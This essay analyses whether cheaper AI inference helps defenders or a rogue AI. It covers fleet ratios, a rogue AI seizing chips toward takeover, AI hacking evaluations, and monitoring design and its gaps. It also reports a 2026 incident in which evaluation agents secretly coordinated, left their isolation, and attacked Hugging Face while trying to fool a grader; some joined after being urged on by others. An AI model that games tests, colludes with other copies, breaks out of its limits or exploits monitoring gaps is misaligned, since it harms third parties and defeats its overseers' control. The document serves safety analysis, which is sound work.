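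Smaller models avoid the problem. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the performance of the leading models within a year. Scattered home computers could therefore run models with last year's abilities well but run this year's leading models badly. Old hijacked machines would widen the difference, because inference performance can improve from one chip to another by much more than raw calculating speed suggests, according to Bogaart and colleagues.

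If scattered chips got only half of a tenfold gain, the rogue fleet would grow to 5,000 while the aligned fleet grew to 990,000, and the ratio of aligned to rogue copies would improve to 198 to 1. How much less scattered chips would gain is uncertain, and the difference would disappear if the rogue AI got into a proper data center.

### When the rogue side moves first

Most of this favors the defenders, so unequal gains are a worry only if the rogue AI is sometimes quicker. It might install a widely known improvement while companies are still testing it. It would also read published research and keep its own discoveries secret. With 1% of the copies, it would probably make only a small fraction of the discoveries, so slow adoption by the defenders seems a bigger danger than secret inventions.

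| Who has the tenfold gain | Aligned copies | Rogue copies | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the rogue side | 99,000 | 10,000 | About 10 to 1 |
| Only the defenders | 990,000 | 1,000 | 990 to 1 |
| Both | 990,000 | 10,000 | 99 to 1 |

The defenders outnumber the rogue copies in every row, and the first row applies only until the defenders catch up. The long-term outcome depends on whether the rogue AI can turn its temporary gain into a permanent one. Suppose it seizes another 1% of the world's chips before the defenders catch up. Once they have the gain too, they have 980,000 copies to the rogue AI's 20,000, and that 49 to 1 ratio lasts until somebody takes the chips back. If the rogue AI doubled its share of chips in each of five such periods, it would end up with 32% of the world's total.

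The end of that process is what Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* called a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to take over the world. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, argued in 2019 that gaining one doesn't require a sudden leap in ability. If AI speeds up progress in general, a lead of a few months can amount to as much technological progress as a lead of decades once did.

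Both were thinking mainly of the most advanced AI project, which would usually have far more chips than a rogue fleet. The first-mover argument therefore favors the defenders if the leader's AI is aligned. It works against them if that AI goes rogue, or if a smaller rogue fleet gets ahead for long enough to seize hardware. Five successive doublings don't seem very likely in the second case, because each theft would be larger and easier to see than the last, but one window could be enough for an attack that doesn't need much hardware.

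### Most copies have other jobs

So far all 99,000 aligned copies have counted as defenders, but most of them would probably be doing ordinary work, as Barak's scheme allows. If only 2% of the aligned copies work on defense, 1,980 defending copies face 1,000 rogue ones, a ratio of about 2 to 1.

The outcome after a tenfold gain depends on what companies do with the 891,000 new aligned copies.

| Share of the new copies that goes to defense | Defending copies | Rogue copies | Defenders per rogue copy |
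|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,980 | 10,000 | 0.2 |
| 1% | 10,890 | 10,000 | 1.1 |
| 2% | 19,800 | 10,000 | 2 |
| 5% | 46,530 | 10,000 | 4.7 |

If the whole gain goes to commercial work, the rogue copies outnumber the defending ones five to one. Defenders who adopt the gain late would face the same ratio, but only until they catch up, whereas a company that prefers to sell its extra copies may keep doing so for years.

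The 2% is invented, and ordinary work and defense overlap. A commercial copy that writes careful code leaves fewer flaws for an attacker to find. In an emergency, companies could also move copies from the other 97,020 to defense, but they would need to notice the emergency first, and the copies would need access to the systems under attack. Pilz, Heim and Brown point out that defensive AI may need legal permission to enter sensitive networks or act without human approval.

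### Will businesses use up the gain?

When people respond to greater efficiency by using more of something, economists call it a *rebound*. A rebound large enough to raise total use is known as the Jevons paradox. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, invoked the paradox in 2025 when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheaply trained model and some investors expected demand for chips to fall.

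An essay published by Epoch AI makes the same prediction as he does but questions his reason. Most studies of energy find that efficiency reduces total use. Better fuel economy mostly saves drivers money, while greater efficiency in water markets has often increased total water use. The size of the rebound varies by market, and the essay argues that for AI it depends on how easily AI can replace other things businesses pay for, above all labor. Spending on computing hardware is about 0.6% of US economic output, and wages are about 60%. If AI could do most jobs, companies would have reason to spend up to 100 times as much on computing as they do now.

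The essay's evidence is that spending on AI computing rose more than a thousandfold while the computing needed to train a model of given ability fell about threefold a year. Efficiency didn't stop spending from rising, but models also became much more useful over the period, which would have raised spending anyway. The essay also describes a precedent that points the other way. Spending on computers rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of economic output in 2000, and then its share declined even though computers kept getting cheaper.

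The capacity left for defense depends largely on how much commercial demand grows. In the running example, if the price of a copy falls tenfold and commercial demand grows about threefold, businesses would want about 307,000 of the 990,000 available copies, leaving plenty of cheap spare capacity for defense. If demand grew twentyfold instead, businesses would want about 1.9 million copies and would bid against each other and the defenders for chips.

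Commercial bidding for chip time would hurt defenders on a fixed budget. If the price of chip time doesn't change, a tenfold efficiency gain lets them run 19,800 copies instead of 1,980. If commercial demand triples the price, they can run only 6,600. A rogue AI on stolen chips doesn't pay the higher price, so it can still run 10,000 copies.

### A fixed share for safety

Barak's proposal in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* avoids this problem because it reserves a fraction of the computing power itself. At 2%, the defenders get 19,800 copies regardless of chip prices, and the ratio stays at 2 to 1.

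Barak offers it as an alternative to a plan in which developers first build an AI that is good at research, use it to solve the safety problem, and only then release powerful AI to everyone. He doubts there will be a long enough pause for this. He expects abilities to improve unevenly and several competing developers to deploy them as they arrive, so businesses will already depend on AI in dangerous settings by the time an AI is a superhuman safety researcher. He therefore thinks the defensive work has to happen alongside the commercial work.

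A fixed share for defense keeps the ratio of defenders to rogue copies constant, so it works only if the starting ratio is high enough. If safety takes ten defenders per rogue copy, 2% is too little at any scale, and the share in the running example would have to be about 10%. Barak gives no number. The share would also have to rise if attack has higher returns to scale than defense.

Someone also has to hold companies to any commitment to reserve computing for safety. A company can't sell the computing it reserves, and much of the benefit goes to other people, so a company that reserves 10% is at a disadvantage against a rival that reserves nothing. Pilz, Heim and Brown expect that large developers may have too little incentive to build defenses and that governments may have to pay for them. Some companies already do part of this voluntarily. For example, Anthropic gave selected firms early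 access to a flaw-finding model through Project Glasswing.

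## What a token buys in attack and in defense

Reserving a share of computing power for defense keeps the number of defending copies growing in step with the rogue fleet. The extra copies might still help one side more than the other, in which case rA and rD in the ratio formula differ. Researchers have come closest to measuring those exponents in computer security. They give an AI model a budget of tokens, let it attack a practice network, and record how much further it gets when they raise the budget. They have measured defense much less often.

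### How far a bigger budget takes an attacker

AISI's best-known practice network is The Last Ones, the simulated company mentioned in the previous section. The model starts with access to the network and must take control of all of it in a 32-step attack, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

AISI first tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a budget of 10 million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released eighteen months later, completed 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59% and required no special skill from the operator.

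AISI describes the relationship as log-linear, meaning each tenfold increase in tokens adds roughly the same number of steps. Opus 4.6 went from about 10 steps at 10 million tokens to about 16 at 100 million, so the first 10 million tokens produced more progress than the next 90 million. Progress had not leveled off at 100 million.

Newer models have since reached the end of the network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a newer version of Mythos Preview and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and covered a second network, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on an industrial control system. The last three rows below are for Zero Energy, a hardened network that AISI built without a planted route in. The run counts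 for the two Astra models come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

| Model | Practice network | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | None (average 16 of 32 steps) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 (average 22 steps) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
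| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Even a capable model needs many tokens for a long attack. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model finished The Last Ones, a long attack task, with fewer than 30 million tokens. On a separate set of shorter hacking tasks, models solved about 8% only when they had at least 10 million tokens, and some of those took up to 50 million. An AI agent also uses more tokens on jobs that would take a skilled person longer, from millions for an hour's work to billions for a week's.

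These results allow a rough estimate of the returns to scale in attack. When AISI allowed 50 million tokens per task instead of 2.5 million, the longest hacking jobs that the leading models could do 80% of the time went from about two hours of expert work to about 14. Twenty times as many tokens let the models do jobs about seven times as long. At that rate, a tenfold efficiency gain would let them do jobs about 4.5 times as long, which corresponds to an r of about 0.65 if we measure an attacker's strength by the length of job it can do. For another recent model, whose longest jobs went from about 40 minutes to about four hours, r is about 0.6. These are only two rough data points, and job length is an arbitrary measure of strength. The argument also requires the same figure for defense.

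An operator could use a tenfold gain to make ten attempts instead of one longer one. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, as the first version of Mythos Preview seemed to have on The Last Ones, ten independent attempts have a 97% chance of at least one success. But AISI doesn't penalize models for setting off alarms, and on a guarded network an early failure could ruin the later attempts.

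Repetition also works better for some jobs than others. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at AISI, 2026) compared one long attempt with several short ones for the same total budget. Splitting the budget worked best for answering questions and worst for jobs like software engineering, where each action changes the situation the model is working in. A long intrusion is more like software engineering, so extra copies can't always replace letting one copy continue.

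### Breunig's spending contest

The day after AISI published its April results, Drew Breunig, who writes about AI, argued from them in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* that to make a program secure, its owner has to spend more tokens looking for flaws than attackers will spend exploiting them. If models keep finding ways in for as long as someone pays for tokens, he reasoned, the side that buys more tokens wins. He compared this to Bitcoin's *proof of work*, in which computers compete to solve a puzzle by trial and error, and those that do more computing are more likely to win.

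On this view, cheaper inference doesn't help the owner, because attackers will spend up to what a successful attack is worth. Suppose a flaw is worth $100,000 to thieves and tokens cost $1 per million. Thieves would buy up to 100 billion tokens, so the owner has to buy more. If the price falls tenfold, both sides buy ten times as many, and the owner still has to spend more than $100,000. Breunig concludes that the cost of security is "fixed by the market value of an exploit".

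This example puts the symmetry argument in dollars. A constant ratio does little for an owner who is already at a disadvantage. But owners can share the cost of defense, because many companies build on the same open-source software. If 1,000 of them each spent $200 checking one shared program, together they would outspend the thieves in the example. Breunig grants that a flaw in such a program is also worth more to attackers.

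Breunig's argument goes further than the test results. AISI built weaknesses into The Last Ones, so the test measures how far a model gets through a vulnerable network. It doesn't show that a carefully checked program will keep yielding new flaws for as long as someone keeps searching. Breunig also says that none of the models showed diminishing returns. The models were still improving, but log-linear progress is a case of diminishing returns, since each further step takes more tokens than the last.

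Breunig's estimate of $12,500 for one Mythos attempt, or $125 per million tokens, also looks too high. AISI's runs of the same length with Opus 4.6 cost about 85 cents per million. Breunig probably charged every token at the highest rate, but most tokens in a long run are text the model is rereading, which sellers usually charge much less for. At a more realistic price, an attacker can make far more attempts for the same money, though by Breunig's argument so can the owner.

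A rogue AI would fit the argument poorly. It might want control of a network for reasons unrelated to what thieves would pay, so owners couldn't use the market price to decide how much checking is enough. Its chips would limit how much computing it could put into an attack. In the running example, it could put all 1,000 copies onto one program, and an efficiency gain would raise that to 10,000 even if the program's value stayed the same.

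### Sanfilippo's reply

Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the Redis database and blogs as antirez, thinks proof of work is the wrong comparison for finding flaws in code. With enough computing, anyone is certain to solve a proof-of-work puzzle. He argues that a model will reason differently each time it reads the same code, but that there are only so many useful lines of reasoning to follow. Once it has tried them all, he says, its intelligence limits what it can find, and extra tokens add nothing.

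His example is a flaw in the operating system OpenBSD, caused by several mistakes that do harm only in combination. To understand it, a model has to see how they fit together. He says he tested weaker models on it. Some reported a problem in roughly the right place, but they were guessing from what flawed code usually looks like and could not explain the real danger. Somewhat stronger models were less likely to report anything, because they made fewer false guesses but still didn't understand the flaw. He concludes that better models, and faster access to them, will decide who wins.

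The disagreement is about how likely a single search is to find a given flaw. If the searches are independent, the chances add up like this:

| Chance that one search finds the flaw | 1 search | 10 searches | 100 searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 65% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | About 10% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A tenfold efficiency gain moves both sides one column to the right. Breunig's argument describes the first row and Sanfilippo's the last. The middle row fits neither argument well, because an attacker with enough copies eventually finds the flaw, but only after spending a lot. Sanfilippo would probably say that the table overstates the value of repetition, since later searches mostly retrace earlier ones.

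### Which of them the tests support

AISI's results give both Breunig and Sanfilippo some support. McFadyen and colleagues gave ten models up to 50 million tokens on each of 71 hacking tasks, and all ten were still improving at the limit. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, had stopped improving at a low level, as Sanfilippo would predict. The newer version of Mythos Preview had also leveled off, but near the top. AISI had expected the first version to keep improving beyond 100 million tokens, so Breunig's premise was reasonable when he wrote, but it may not hold for the strongest models on a network this easy.

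Better models have mattered more than bigger budgets so far. Over eighteen months, the progress models made with 10 million tokens rose almost sixfold, while using ten times as many tokens added at most 59%. If Opus 4.6 kept gaining about six steps for every tenfold increase in tokens, it would need about 40 billion to average all 32 steps. The newer Mythos Preview finished the whole network in six of ten attempts with no more than 100 million. The 40 billion figure is only a rough guide to the gap between the two models, because the steps aren't equally hard.

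Sanfilippo's best evidence comes from Zero Energy. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on The Last Ones when AISI compared models in July 2026, ahead of Claude Mythos 5. Sol then failed every attempt on Zero Energy, which GPT-6 Astra completed every time. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking ability, reports a less extreme jump on 226 challenges built around real systems, of which Astra solved 86 and Sol 34.

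Once a model can do a job, the cost tends to fall quickly. GPT-6 Astra's typical successful run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours and cost $429. GPT-6.2 Astra cut the cost to $168, using 73.1 million tokens, Help Net Security reports. An attacker who could afford ten takeovers with the first model could therefore afford about 25 with the second.

Cheap models save money on tasks they can do. On the hacking tasks both models solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 per task with Claude Opus 4.5 and 28 cents with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, about 45 times less. But on The Last Ones, V4-Pro didn't get as far as Sonnet 4.5. A criminal with a fixed budget would do best using V4-Pro against many weakly protected targets, but V4-Pro would be a poor choice against a well-protected one.

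The results also weaken the symmetry argument. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually reach higher scores with large budgets, mostly because they can solve harder tasks and solve them more consistently. AISI and Irregular saw a similar pattern in earlier tests, where older models gained less from extra tokens. If both sides receive the same tenfold gain, the side with the newer model gets more out of it. This would help defenders against a rogue AI that had been running the same stolen weights for a year, but it would also help a rogue AI against a hospital that uses last year's software.

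### Knowing when the job is done

AISI found that extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by testing whether an attack succeeds. It helps little when this feedback is weak or missing. An intruder gets very clear feedback because it can tell whether it has gained access.

A defender gets feedback as good as an attacker's on each flaw it finds, because it can try the attack on its own system. But it can't tell when it has found the last flaw. It also has to check its repairs. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of security for AI agents, says that defenders who want a real advantage will need automatic proof that a fix doesn't create new flaws or break the program.

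McFadyen and colleagues measured the value of feedback outside security by letting models answer hard exam questions repeatedly and telling only some of them whether each answer was right. Repeated attempts raised the score by 25 points with feedback and by 9 without it. If this carries over, a defender's returns to extra tokens would fall off sooner than an attacker's, especially late in a search, when the remaining flaws are rare. That would make rD lower than rA. Exam questions have little in common with network security, so this result is a reason to measure the two exponents separately rather than evidence of how far apart they are.

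### Attack and defense in the same contest

*Cybersecurity AI* provides the most direct comparison, using live competitions in which AI agents had to break into the other team's computers while protecting their own. It scored defense in three ways.

| Role | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | Getting into the other side's system | 28.3% |
| Defense | Repairing a flaw | 54.3% |
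| Defense | Repairing it and keeping the service running | 23.9% |
| Defense | Preventing every intrusion | 15.2% |

The AI agents were almost twice as successful at defense as at attack, but only when the defenders didn't have to meet the conditions that real ones face. A company could remove a flaw by switching off the program that contains it, but its customers would lose the service. When the agents had to keep services running, the defenders' success rate fell by more than half. It was lower still when they had to keep every attacker out.

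The gap between attack and either of the stricter versions of defense isn't statistically significant, but that isn't enough to support the researchers' conclusion that the two sides did about equally well. The four percentages match 25, 13, 11 and 7 successes in 46 trials. With so few trials, chance could easily produce the 13-point gap between 28.3% and 15.2%, but the true gap could also be twice as large. The contests also took place in 2025, with agents that had technical problems the researchers have since fixed. The study does show that the definition of successful defense can decide which side appears to be ahead.

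Some later figures favor defenders but deserve caution. Alias Robotics, which develops security agents, reports in *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* that attackers' success rate fell to between 0% and 55% when an automated defender changed the network's settings during the attack. At the top of that range, attackers still succeeded more often than they failed, and the company has an interest in the result.

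AISI tried a more ordinary kind of defense by having several AI models look for weaknesses in a test version of its own cloud systems. Every model found something worth fixing, which suggests that defenders can benefit from searching even without access to the best model. However, one basic commercial alarm system flagged none of the agents' activity as a security event, which is a concern for anyone who relies on such systems to detect intruders.

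In a 2025 contest run by DARPA, a US military research agency, AI systems repaired planted flaws for about $152 each, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Cyber Challenge Winners Revealed in DARPA's $4M Cybersecurity Showdown*. GPT-6.2 Astra needed a similar amount, $168, to take over Zero Energy, but a takeover gives the attacker the whole network, while a repair closes one flaw. The owner of a network with 50 flaws would pay about $7,600 to close them all, so comparing the price of a repair with the price of a takeover doesn't settle whether cheaper AI copies help both sides equally.

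### What each side gets paid

Tokens can also earn different amounts of money for attackers and defenders. The clearest case is the *smart contract*, a program on a blockchain such as Ethereum that holds money and moves it automatically. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026), which reassesses a smart contract benchmark for AI agents, points out that attacks on these programs often cause instant, irreversible losses. Developers try to find flaws before attackers do by hiring security firms or holding contests in which independent auditors search for them within a fixed period.

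A thief who finds a flaw in a contract can take all the money it holds, while an outside researcher who reports the flaw gets a reward, often a fraction of that amount. If searching a contract costs $20 and one contract in 100 has a flaw, finding a flaw costs $2,000 on average. The table shows how much money a flawed contract must hold for each kind of searcher to break even.

| | Thief, who takes everything | Researcher, who gets 10% |
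|---|---|---|
| Search costs $20 | $2,000 | $20,000 |
| Search costs $2, after a tenfold gain | $200 | $2,000 |

The ratio between the columns is the same in both rows, as expected from the symmetry argument. But the range where only thieves have a reason to look has dropped from contracts holding $2,000–$20,000 to those holding $200–$2,000. If small contracts are more common than large ones, there are now more contracts that are worth robbing but not worth an outsider's time to protect.

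The owner of a flawed contract has a better reason to search for the flaw than a researcher does, because the owner could lose all the money in it. If thieves are sure to find the flaw, the $20 search becomes worthwhile for the owner at the same contract value as for the thief. The gap between thief and researcher therefore depends mostly on who pays for the search, and it shrinks if owners pay for their own. Thieves also face drawbacks that these numbers leave out, including the risk of prison. That risk narrows the gap for human criminals, but a rogue AI wouldn't face it.

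Owners still have to find more flaws than thieves do. Suppose a program has ten flaws and one search has a 30% chance of finding each of them. A thief has a 97% chance of finding at least one flaw in a single search, while the owner needs about 15 searches to have a 95% chance of finding all ten. An owner with 15 times the thief's budget can run that many, and in the running example the aligned side as a whole has far more than that. A small business probably doesn't. Once both sides search thoroughly, the finite supply of flaws favors the owner, as Garfinkel and Dafoe's model predicts.

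### What the practice networks leave out

Besides the missing human defenders and the router mistake, several features of Zero Energy made the attack easier than a real one would be. The developer's safeguards against hacking were off, as was one of Windows' built-in security features, and the network's software lacked the latest updates. Other features may have made the attacks harder. Zero Energy had none of the old machines and careless users that real companies accumulate. AISI also ran the models without human help, and a skilled operator or a bigger budget might have improved their results.

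Help Net Security reports that Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the Zero Energy result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organization. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could get into some British company networks by themselves.

The tests also measure only part of the work an attack takes. The model starts inside the network with a clear goal, so the tests leave out choosing a victim, getting in and using whatever the attacker steals. On the hacking tasks and The Last Ones, AISI also told models whether they had succeeded. Performance varies a good deal around the averages, too. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the set.

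Small token budgets distort test results in a different way. AISI's standard hacking test allows 2.5 million tokens per task. When AISI allowed 50 million, the upward trend in the length of job that leading models could complete was about 60% steeper. A safety test with a small budget therefore shows what an attacker can do today for a small sum. If inference became ten times cheaper, the same sum would buy the results of a test ten times as large, and AISI warns that abilities too expensive to use now may become affordable.

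### Work that doesn't wait on thinking

All of this concerns a field where the work is mostly thinking and typing, and extra tokens help much less in some other fields. When McFadyen and colleagues raised the token budget from 16,000 to 10 million on HealthBench, a test of medical advice, scores rose by only 0.3 points on average. Models that had already given about their best answer had no way to find out what was wrong with it.

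Physical work sets a firmer limit, since cheaper inference doesn't make bacteria grow faster or laboratory equipment arrive sooner. If a tenfold gain made all the thinking in a project ten times faster, everything else would still take just as long.

| Share of the project's time spent on thinking | How much faster the whole project gets |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times |

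A project to build a biological weapon and a project to test and manufacture a vaccine against it would probably both be near the top of this table. If so, a tenfold gain hardly changes either side's speed, and the balance depends mostly on who has laboratories, materials and trained people.

Breaking into a computer network is near the bottom of the table. Defending one is probably in the middle, because the owner has to test repairs and persuade people to install them. If 90% of an attack and 50% of a defense were thinking, making that thinking ten times faster would make the attack 5.3 times faster and the defense only 1.8 times faster, even if both sides had equally capable AI.

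## Whether the defenders' own copies can be relied on

In the running example, all 99,000 aligned copies are on the defenders' side. If 10% of them went over to the rogue side, 89,100 aligned copies would face 10,900 rogue ones, and the ratio would fall from 99 to 1 to about 8 to 1. That is slightly worse for the defenders than a tenfold efficiency gain that reached only the rogue side. A later gain that reached both sides equally would leave the ratio at about 8 to 1.

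The drop is steep because the rogue fleet starts so small that a tenth of the aligned fleet is almost ten times its size. Copies that stopped working would matter much less, since the ratio would still be 89 to 1 if 10% of the aligned copies did nothing. Copies changing sides are more dangerous when few of the aligned copies work on defense. If 2% of them do, and 10% of the whole aligned fleet changes sides, 1,782 defenders face 10,900 attackers.

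### Why copies fail together

In a workforce of 99,000 people, everyone has a different history, so a trick that corrupts one person often fails on the next. But copies of one AI model all run from the same weights, so whatever leads one copy to misbehave will probably lead others to do so in the same situation, an example of *correlated failure*.

Suppose each copy of a model has a 1% chance of turning against its operators in some crisis. On average, 990 of the 99,000 copies would turn, but how widely the actual number could vary depends on whether the copies turn independently.

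| | Copies that change sides | Ratio of aligned to rogue copies |
|---|---|---|
| Copies fail independently | Close to 990 every time | About 49 to 1 |
| Copies fail together | None, 99% of the time | 99 to 1 |
| | All 99,000, 1% of the time | No defenders left |

An efficiency gain doesn't help when copies fail together, because 990,000 copies of one model still have a 1% chance of all going rogue. Extra copies don't make checking much safer either. If five reviewers each miss 10% of attacks independently, all five will miss a given attack one time in 100,000, but five copies with the same blind spot will all miss it one time in ten.

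Real fleets fall in between. Copies get different jobs and make some random choices, so a flaw they all share shows up only in the copies that encounter its trigger. In *Machines of Faithful Obedience*, Barak says he worries more about partial success at alignment than about total failure. Developers might make AI safe enough to deploy, then find out too late that it behaves badly in unusual cases.

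A larger fleet encounters those cases more often. If a model misbehaves on one task in a million and 99,000 copies each do 100 tasks a day, about ten copies misbehave every day. A tenfold gain would raise that to about 100. A commenter on Barak's essay described a worse possibility, in which a very capable AI passes every check while pursuing different long-run aims. Every copy would then have the flaw all the time.

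### The Hugging Face incident

The best-documented case of copies misbehaving together happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. In the test, ExploitGym, a model has to break into a piece of software by using a known flaw in it. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant them to work alone, without internet access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of those went on to attack Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

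The agents seem to have been trying to pass the test. Many had tasks that couldn't be solved, so they looked for a way to fool the grading program and tried to find data at Hugging Face that would show how it worked. Most already had the right answer but expected the grader to reject it because they hadn't found it in the intended way. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its grader didn't check how agents got their answers, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

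METR looked at 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began. More than 90% quickly joined in, recognizing that the attack was unethical and outside their task but thinking it would help the group. This looks a lot like correlated failure, though it probably overstates how readily a typical copy of that model would misbehave. The 533 had already stayed on a message board they weren't supposed to have, and most of the agents OpenAI launched never used it.

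The agents also influenced one another. OpenAI describes one agent that hesitated because the attack went beyond its instructions, then carried on when another posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. A rogue AI might be able to recruit aligned copies in the same way if it found somewhere to leave them messages.

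The incident somewhat supports the view that absolute numbers matter. METR judged that the group reached milestones that even very long-running agents of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. Some agents with little of their budget left gave up their own tasks to run experiments for the others. But METR couldn't tell how much of this coordination helped and how much was a distraction. The agents also never found a general way to fool the grader during the period METR studied.

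### Who noticed, and when

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings before the breach. The dates below come mainly from the technical report OpenAI published in August.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission |
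| June 27 | A security alert leads staff to the hacking test, and they decide not to stop it |
| July 5 | After an outage, OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of a shared internal service, and shuts it down |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| July 11 to 13 | Agents break into Hugging Face, which then locks them out |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| July 19 and 20 | A new alert leads OpenAI to its agents, and then to their role in the break-in |

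Hugging Face discovered the break-in before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. Hugging Face could tell that an AI system had done it, and later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, but didn't know which model was involved, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI's staff had evidence of the message board by late June, but the leaders handling the July 5 problem didn't understand its significance.

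The delay is weak evidence about AI monitors, because none were running on these tests. OpenAI already used AI to read its models' reasoning in much of its other work, but not yet in the hacking evaluations.

### What a test setting can show

Several features of the test made misbehavior more likely. OpenAI had switched off its safeguards against hacking so that it could measure the models' full ability. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Some agents also had far larger reasoning budgets than OpenAI's customers can buy.

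OpenAI later found in its own tests, which it calls preliminary, that a model's tendency to attack outside systems could fall more than 100-fold when it ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. Even so, the 90% figure is a poor guide to how many aligned copies would change sides during ordinary work. The incident is also weak evidence about an AI that wants to take control, since these agents were trying to pass a test. METR didn't investigate whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances.

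The test does show that hundreds of copies can join an attack that no person ordered, and that good behavior can depend heavily on a model's surroundings. Defenders control those surroundings for their own copies, but not for stolen ones. In the comments on his essay, Barak noted that people argue about whether researchers have caught models misbehaving or "entrapped" them. He thinks developers should build models that behave well even when researchers try to entrap them, because computer security attacks that practitioners once dismissed as academic have often become practical.

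### How monitoring scales

Barak argues in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* that detecting dangerous behavior matters more than preventing it. He cites a colleague's remark that alarms, not locks, keep houses from being burgled. A model that relies on refusing has to guess why someone is asking, even when nine out of ten people with the same biology question have good reasons. A monitor can flag the question without turning anyone away, so the developer can investigate on weaker suspicion.

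Barak thinks monitoring may need more computing than the work itself. If it needed the same amount, the defenders in the running example could run it and still have 49,500 working copies, or about 50 for each rogue copy. If a tenth of the fleet changed sides, they would have only 8 for each rogue copy.

The number of AI monitors can grow with the number of copies they watch. If one monitor can watch ten working copies, monitors take up one eleventh of the fleet whether it has 11,000 copies or 110,000. The number of human reviewers doesn't grow this way. Suppose a company runs 30,000 copies that each take 1,000 actions a day, and its monitors wrongly flag 0.1% of those actions. The table assumes that a person takes five minutes to check each flag and works eight hours a day.

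| | Before a tenfold gain | After |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per day | 30 million | 300 million |
| False alarms per day | 30,000 | 300,000 |
| People needed to check them | About 310 | About 3,100 |
| People needed if a second AI dismisses 99% | About 3 | About 31 |

Nearly all of the flags would be false. If ten of the 30 million actions were real attacks and the monitors caught them all, about one flag in 3,000 would be a real attack. The company could make its monitors less sensitive, but they would miss more attacks. The second AI keeps the human workload manageable, but any attack it wrongly dismisses never reaches a person. Barak's plan to investigate on weak suspicion therefore works at scale only if AI does most of the investigating.

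OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system with several layers, starting with *activation probes*, which are checks for warning signs in a model's internal activity that take little computing power. AI reviewers and investigating agents come next, and people respond last. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that OpenAI deliberately accepts some false alarms from the probes and sends a random 5% of the activity they don't flag for further review. That sample won't catch most of what the probes miss, but it can help OpenAI estimate how much they miss. Training runs for its most advanced models skip the probes and go straight to an AI reviewer.

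False alarms can also stop legitimate work. After the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects its staff to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

### What the laboratories' monitoring covers

Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the records of the Hugging Face incident through its improved system. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had used its investigation to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behavior, so the replay is a weak test of how they would handle something new. A real case in September is better evidence. A model in training reached the internet, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and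 a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) reports that, outside the training of its most advanced models, OpenAI's alerts reached people only during office hours. OpenAI had turned those alerts off for its staff's use of the coding tool Codex. METR and Redwood Research tested an earlier version of the monitoring system and found that about 10% of the Codex activity that should have been monitored may have gone unreviewed between May and July. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the problems they found.

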